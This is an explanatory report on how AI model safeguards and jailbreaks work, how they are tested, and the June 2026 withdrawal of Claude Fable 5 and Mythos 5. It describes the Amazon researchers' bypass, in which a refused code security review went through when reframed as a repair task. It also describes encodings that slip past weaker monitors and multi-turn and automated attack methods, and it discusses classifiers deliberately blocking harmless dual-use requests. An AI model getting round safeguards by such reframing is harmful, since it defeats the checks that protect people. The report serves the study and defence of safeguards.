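# Withdrawing Access to AI Models over Weaknesses in Their Safeguards

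## How AI model safeguards work and how they fail

A large language model is an AI system that answers written requests, or prompts, with text, computer code or actions on a computer. The most capable models can help a biologist plan an experiment or a programmer find flaws in software, and the same skills would help someone make a weapon or break into a bank's network. Companies therefore release these models with safeguards, which are any measures that keep a deployed model from helping with dangerous tasks. A jailbreak, which some writers call a bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

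Early chatbots were very easy to jailbreak, and developers usually responded by fixing the weakness. But in June 2026, after a report of a jailbreak, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic, an American AI company, to take two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Whether withdrawal (ending access to a released model for some or all users) is a sensible response to a jailbreak depends on what the jailbreak lets people do, which in turn depends on how the model's safeguards fit together.

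### The path of one request

Fable 5 is a good example because Anthropic has described the model's safeguards in some detail, though Anthropic is a party to the dispute. Suppose a user asks the model to break into a server.

The first safeguard is access control, which limits who can use a model before it receives any text. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. At launch on June 9, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Access controls help when the wording of a request doesn't reveal the user's intent. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may type exactly what a criminal types. Access controls fail when an approved user turns out to be dishonest or a thief has an approved user's password.

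Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that read the request and the answer and block what they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's basic design dates from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier reads only the input, and another reads only the output as the model produces it. The output classifier can catch an attack whose purpose shows only in the answer, while the input classifier screens for prompts designed to get an answer past the output classifier. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added a classifier that evaluates the output in the context of the conversation. It also saves computing power by running a more demanding check only on material that a lighter check has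 flagged. Anything the lighter check misses therefore never reaches the more demanding one.

The model itself sits between the two classifiers, and its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Trained refusals alone are weak against a determined attacker. Anthropic reported that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without its first-generation classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals also tend to weaken over a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tried about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). About 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Against Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from low single digits to between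 11% and 16%. Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, so a good score on one kind of test does not reliably predict a good score on the other.

If a classifier flags a user's request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This arrangement serves people with honest questions better than a flat refusal would, but anyone whose request is flagged still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 can and will provide.

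The last layer is reviewing traffic after the model has responded. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly so that it can find attacks that operate across many requests, which a classifier that checks each exchange as it happens could easily miss. Later review can identify a new jailbreak, but it cannot undo the answers already given.

Developers call this stacking "defence in depth". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If one layer misses a tenth of attacks and the next misses a tenth of what remains, only one attack in a hundred gets through both. Real layers rarely work this well together, because attackers look for prompts that defeat several at once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the British government's AI Security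 Institute (UK AISI), notes that a capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. A conversation in that encoding could get past both the input and output classifiers. The testers also found uneven coverage, since developers may build a monitoring layer for one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons, and leave others less protected. Some malicious requests got a direct answer without a jailbreak.

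### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. Universal jailbreaks worry developers far more because attackers can reuse them.

Definitions differ on how wide a range of requests a universal jailbreak must work on. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single field, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher whose team tests models with the leading developers, requires a method that consistently yields harmful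 and accurate information through the many exchanges that a real harmful project would take.

These differences affect what people can truthfully claim. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In its launch post, it had said that UK AISI "made progress towards one" in a brief test. CNAS, citing the model's documentation, says the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. These statements can all be true if "universal" is defined strictly enough.

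### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is hard to police because so much of it is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. A defender scans code for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in order to fix them, and an attacker scans the same code in order to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
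- high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing and developing exploits;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

The company intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two categories and allow the last. The classifiers allow some low-risk dual use, but the company admits that they block a large fraction of it.

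It does so on purpose. A classifier makes mistakes in both directions, and a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, usually costs much less than help with a serious attack. So Anthropic sets the boundary well to the safe side of where it thinks the danger starts. The safety margin is the resulting band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Its width is a choice: Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would trigger on many fewer benign requests than at launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates the idea with two diagrams, one comparing a normal margin with a wider one (rows A and B) and one showing three kinds of jailbreak (rows C to E). Together they come to this:

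| Row | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal margin | The classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless |
| B | Wider margin, as on Fable 5 | More false positives, but fewer harmful requests get through |
| C | Minor jailbreak | The user gets an answer from inside the margin, very unlikely to be harmful |
| D | Narrow harmful jailbreak | The user gets one specific kind of harmful help |
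| E | Universal jailbreak | The user gets a whole class of harmful help |

In rows C, D and E, someone has bypassed the classifier, but only in D and E have they clearly obtained anything dangerous. A headline about a jailbreak of Fable 5 could describe any of the three. A wider margin should also lead to more jailbreaks in row C, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests. A cautious developer can therefore end up with more reports of trivial jailbreaks.

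Anthropic defined these rows itself, though, and decided which jailbreaks belong in each. It places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in row C. That includes the one behind the June order, in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Row C is for requests that are probably harmless, yet Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use. Anthropic does say that row C extends "sometimes into ambiguously harmful behavior", and it argues that weaker models could have written the same code. The boundary is also unclear because Anthropic counts finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could easily find the same flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. The request alone doesn't show which applies, and the classification can change when a competitor releases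 a better model.

An answer that breaks the rules may also be useless. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the information may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted sensitive material from Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. By that standard, the minor jailbreaks in row C would hardly count as jailbreaks. Counts of working techniques are ambiguous in the same way. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall writes for 0DIN, a security group with an interest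 in the subject. The drop is steep, but the totals do not show which row each of the 11 belongs in.

### Why nobody expects complete resistance

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and CNAS gives the practical reason. A model learns from examples roughly which requests are allowed and which are forbidden. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly to prompts unlike the ones it trained on, and an attacker can search for requests it misjudges.

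Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a mathematical argument based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as a finite set of rules for telling acceptable prompts from undesirable ones, and concludes that for any such set, some prompt will evade it. Adding a rule against that prompt produces a new finite set, to which the same argument applies. Blocking every prompt does not solve the problem, because Vassilev's definition also requires the system to process acceptable prompts.

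The proof shows only that some prompt will evade the guardrails, not how long it would take to find or whether the model's answer would help anyone do harm. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding such a prompt. Vassilev recommends continually searching for weaknesses, updating the guardrails and planning for quick recovery, until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

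Some safeguards have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert work for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In July 2026 FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with publicly documented techniques at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using the same techniques, it found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its test a floor, and an attacker with new techniques might do better. The difference between models seems to come more from the effort developers put into safeguards than from capability, since the institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

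The gains can also reverse. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method that refines attacks using only a model's responses, and CNAS says this method made jailbreaks easier to find again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on worst-case robustness as slow and says attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Jailbreaks and software flaws

Software also always has vulnerabilities, and people still use it. Jailbreaks are comparable up to a point, but they are harder to deal with.

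Engineers can usually agree on what a program with an ordinary software flaw should have done. Assessing a jailbreak requires judging how dangerous the model's answer is and whether it was available elsewhere. Security teams rate software vulnerabilities on a common scale, but AI developers had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks when the June order arrived.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can often find and rewrite the faulty lines. A model has no such lines, so the developer trains the model or a classifier on more examples, which shifts a statistical boundary and may block honest users. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique stops it in over 99% of cases, which is a good rate but not a guarantee, and it applies only to that technique. To prove the repair complete, the developer would have to rule out every other way of phrasing the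 request, and Vassilev points out that human language allows a practically limitless number of them.

### Hosted models and published weights

Everything so far assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner. Each request passes through those computers, so the developer can add a classifier overnight, close an account or switch the model off.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can disable any monitoring layer. The developer cannot patch or withdraw the downloaded copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, since users cannot easily get a model to use knowledge it lacks, but the evidence for this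 is early. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what developers report about their open models and found that information on resistance to tampering was generally absent.

Withdrawing a closed model can limit access to a dangerous capability only until open models catch up. The institute's report, drawing on outside data, put open models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading hosted models, or the removal of one of them, can keep the capability scarce during that time and let defenders prepare. Once someone publishes weights with the same capability, no single provider can cut off access to it.

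## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing them, because the US Department of Commerce had barred foreign nationals from using them. It could do this in an evening because both are hosted models. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from unnamed people on either side, who disagree about some basic facts.

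### Relations before the release

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in conflict for months. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace part of the hostility to a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which no administration had done to a US business before. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

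Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic released an earlier Mythos model to 12 American companies through Project Glasswing and consulted US security agencies about adding about 40 more. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

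Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a similar case, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So at least some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before Amazon's researchers found anything.

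### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9 and says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. Both claims can be true, since officials may have approved a model whose developer openly expected jailbreaks. Anthropic predicted at launch that some would succeed, and repeated this point on June 12 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

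Amazon hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. That week its researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and, according to Herrera and Nolan, promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic.

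Amazon wasn't the only company to call. At least five others contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Friday, June 12, then went roughly like this, in Eastern time:

| Time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours and fail to get it to pull the model | An administration official, to Axios |
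| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Reporting from that week ties the 90-minute deadline to the phone call. By that account, the deadline had passed almost three hours before the written directive arrived. Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), instead describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the written directive.

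Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even within the United States, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

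The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### Eighteen days offline

By Sunday, June 14, senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington. Officials told Axios that the company would meet the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and on a joint framework for judging which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

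Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security startup, organised an open letter from security professionals calling on the administration to reverse the order. The letter had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

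On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. This order makes sense because the government could approve a short list of organisations but could not vet the whole public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon found. According to GovCon Wire, citing CNN, he credited coordination between the company and the government in a social media post. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

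News reports differ on how long the outage lasted. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts it at 18 days, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* round it to two weeks. The dates support 18 days for the controls, and Fable 5 users regained access a day later. Two weeks is accurate only for the first organisations to regain Mythos 5. Fable 5 was offline for about five times as long as it had been online.

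### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, has given the most detailed public description of Amazon's work. She helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting software flaws. Anthropic gave her the research paper privately and asked for her opinion. She believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read it.

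Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works.

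Moussouris considers this everyday work for defenders rather than a jailbreak, since they have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. But a script that checks for a flaw often tries to trigger it, and the same script may show an attacker where to start. This probably explains why others describe the result in more alarming terms. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the worry centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate a vulnerability (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

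Anthropic's own description became less reassuring. On June 12 the company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention the exploit code until its later post, though it said both times that other public models could do the same things.

Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, although he did not claim to have read the paper. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he agreed that Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual vulnerabilities and write proof-of-concept code. He argued that this was far from what makes Mythos dangerous, which is that someone can give it an enormous body of code, such as the core of the Linux operating system, leave it to search for hours and then have it write complete chains of exploits.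 He said Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this.

If Stamos and Moussouris are right, the researchers got past a safeguard without reaching the capabilities it mainly exists to protect. Their agreement is some evidence for this, since both have long experience of this kind of work and Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. It is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader and both she and Stamos campaigned against the order. The long list of signatures adds little on the technical point, because Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed had not yet read the paper.

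### What each side said it knew

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one potential narrow jailbreak, and that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, but the government had not explained why it found the report so worrying.

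David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and imposed controls "reluctantly" when Amodei declined. He disputed that the problem was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

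Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He wrote that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

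These reasons could all have played a part, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile intelligence service is ready to use it. But the reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not stop an outsider who already had access to Mythos. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak was at least the most pressing concern.

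#### Which model someone jailbroke

Anthropic, Sacks and Moussouris all describe a bypass of Fable 5, but Axios reported that Amazon had jailbroken and accessed portions of the "new Mythos model". Some of the discrepancy comes from loose naming, since Axios called Fable 5 a general-use version of Mythos. Moussouris's description also makes a jailbreak of Mythos 5 unlikely, because she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5.

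The phrase "they jailbroke Mythos" suggests that Amazon had unlocked everything Mythos can do. A user who gets past one of Fable 5's safeguards does reach the same underlying model as Mythos, but may get only one kind of answer from it. Sacks's phrase about operating a cyberweapon implies full access to Mythos's abilities, while Stamos and Moussouris describe a more limited bypass.

#### Whether officials asked for a fix first

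Sacks says they did. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything", but the source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Herrera and Nolan also write that officials demanded either a fix or the removal of the models, though their source familiar with Anthropic said the government had given no sign before the warning that it saw a national security threat.

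The accounts agree on more than the quotations suggest. According to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Nobody claims that Anthropic offered to pause access while it investigated. The accounts mainly disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to repair the model. It had most of a working day if the talks that began early on Friday included a clear request for a fix, but only 90 minutes if the first clear demand was the call at 1 p.m. Ninety minutes is hardly enough time to train and test a new classifier, so in that case the company could comply only by switching the models off.

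A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That may be true, but it also means that officials wanted the company to take down a model over a finding before the two sides had examined its severity together.

### The reported demand to block every jailbreak

As the talks went on, it became unclear what Anthropic would have to do to restore access to its models. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Axios described making the models impossible to jailbreak as one possible solution, but noted that this may not be achievable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the other possibility was an "attitude fix" that would leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

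Sacks described a much smaller demand. In his post, quoted in Reece (2026), he called it "a reasonable safety request (ie fixing the jailbreak issue)". Anthropic could meet that request by blocking one technique. It probably could not block every technique, and requiring every company to do so would keep all the leading models off the market.

Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix even the behaviour in the paper, because any attempt would make the model worse at repairing code. Stamos complained that without a written standard, Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the government. He contrasted this with the grounding of an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows why the regulator acted and what it must do before the aircraft can fly again.

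The government eventually accepted a fix for the Amazon technique alone. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic repeated that it expected more jailbreaks. Either the press overstated the demand or officials dropped it during the negotiations.

### Whether politics drove the order

Stamos gave Hendrix two possible explanations for the order. The charitable one was that officials were very worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they did not fully understand. The other was that they wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may warrant export restrictions, raised a similar doubt in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He pointed out that the administration had weakened other export controls while "making no secret of its hostility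 toward Anthropic".

There is evidence of hostility towards Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. After the shutdown, an administration official told Axios "They screwed us", and others complained about how the company communicated. Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat", though the expert's politics have no bearing on whether the technical assessment was correct.

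Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The administration had approved a long list of organisations for access to Mythos that spring, which would make little sense if its only aim was to hurt Anthropic. An official also gave Axios a technical reason for singling out the company, saying that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic had encouraged that view by repeatedly describing its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. Stamos, who defended the company, said it had partly created the situation by playing up their abilities.

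That technical reason is a better argument for controlling Mythos 5 than Fable 5, because it depends on what the underlying model can do, whereas the Amazon finding concerned what a member of the public could get out of the restricted version. On the public evidence, mistrust between the two sides seems to have made officials quicker to act and less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances. Deliberate retaliation is harder to establish. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) observed that Anthropic did not outright allege it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

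### What remains unpublished

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, but outsiders still cannot examine the evidence behind the order. The public knows the Amazon paper only through descriptions by people who have taken a side, and Amazon says it does not share details of its security discussions with governments. It is also unclear what the other companies told officials. CNAS describes researchers at several companies as having jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If officials had a second, more serious finding, their reaction would be easier to understand.

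The government's assessment is missing too. Members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its technical evaluation and its factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence, in a June 18 letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Any technical assessment before the order may therefore have been the work of a single department, in the day or so between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter.

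## How safeguards are tested for weaknesses

The Amazon finding came from one team working on one kind of request. Other people who test the same safeguards reach conclusions ranging from "every system breaks" to "no universal jailbreaks found". Much of the difference comes from how they search for weaknesses and what they count as a success.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to defeat a model's safeguards. An expert tries a prompt, studies the model's response and adjusts the next prompt. Developers have their own red teams, and some also work with government testers such as UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

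Experts have an advantage in testing safeguards because they adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the government teams found universal jailbreaks by disguising harmful text in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences. They also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Someone who only tried prompts copied from the internet would probably not have found these jailbreaks.

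Red teams often report how long it took them to find a universal jailbreak. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says this takes his team about 30 minutes on some providers' latest models and about five hours on others. Time is a reasonable measure of effort, but it also depends on who is testing, because a team that broke last year's version already knows where to look for weaknesses.

Experts have limited time, so testers have to choose which requests to try. The same speaker describes models that look very robust in their system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's tests), but whose toxic output users post online soon after release. Some requests are much easier to unblock than others, and testers learn little about the easy ones by testing the hard ones.

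#### UK AISI's test of Fable 5

UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its brief test of Fable 5. According to CNAS, the institute's technique already worked on long autonomous tasks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The most likely explanation is that UK AISI's technique worked but did not unblock enough kinds of request to count as universal. A jailbreak could keep working through hours of one kind of cyberattack but fail on another kind. FAR.AI's looser test requires a jailbreak to unblock three quarters of the requests in one field, so whether the technique would pass depends on how many cybersecurity requests it unblocked.

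On this reading, Anthropic's statement is true but is weak evidence that Fable 5 could resist a universal jailbreak, because the institute was still making progress in a brief test and an attacker can take longer. Anthropic's other claim, that every jailbreak reported by June 30 gave only minor help, is harder to reconcile with CNAS's account. A technique that works through long autonomous tasks sounds more serious, though much depends on what the tasks were.

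### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The bounty attracts many more people than the developer could hire, and some of them will try things its own staff would not think of. The developer decides in advance which findings qualify for payment.

Anthropic has published figures for two contests on its first-generation classifiers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but nobody got all ten answers. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic reworked it and opened a demonstration with eight levels to the public in February 2025. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight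 levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two contests tested different versions, so the second did not overturn the first. Still, the demonstration showed within a week of opening that the general approach could be broken, despite the 3,000 fruitless hours in the first contest.

Prizes also shape what people look for. Someone whose jailbreak works for only one dangerous task may earn little or nothing from a contest for universal jailbreaks, so they may not report it. A bounty also won't attract someone who would rather use a jailbreak or sell it for more.

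### Automated search

Software can try many more attacks than people can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for instance, covers four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used fewer requests in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* but compared models from four companies. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13.

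The team started with 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from techniques that people had already shared in papers, code repositories and forums. Some blocks carry the harmful request, and others change its setting or form. They combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, far too many to run, so the team ran 1,500 against each model. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand.

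The team tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests chosen to have little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly. Each attack then went through three stages:

1. The team tried it on eight requests in each field and dropped it from any field where it succeeded on fewer than half.
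2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests in that field, again requiring success on half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the field. An attack that succeeded on at least three quarters of them counted as universal.

An answer counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. These are the results:

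| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expert-guided attacks were universal far more often than random ones. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did might get better results.

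Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once without a jailbreak when the team repeated each request ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none. Newer versions weren't always safer. Expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other field Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

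#### How to read the counts and costs

Google DeepMind fairly objected that a simple count of jailbreaks hides differences in their severity. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. The outside experts who reviewed the technical requests also disagreed about some of those on chemistry and explosives, which may have legitimate uses. But an attack had to work on 54 of 72 requests to count, so each jailbreak succeeded repeatedly and not just on trivial questions. The objection is a good reason not to treat Gemini's 249 jailbreaks as equally dangerous, but it does not explain why the same attacks produced no jailbreaks on two other models.

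The totals also include many similar attacks. Two attacks that share most of their building blocks count as two jailbreaks, even though a developer might stop both with one fix. This probably inflates the expert-guided counts especially, because the red-teamer relied on a small set of effective blocks.

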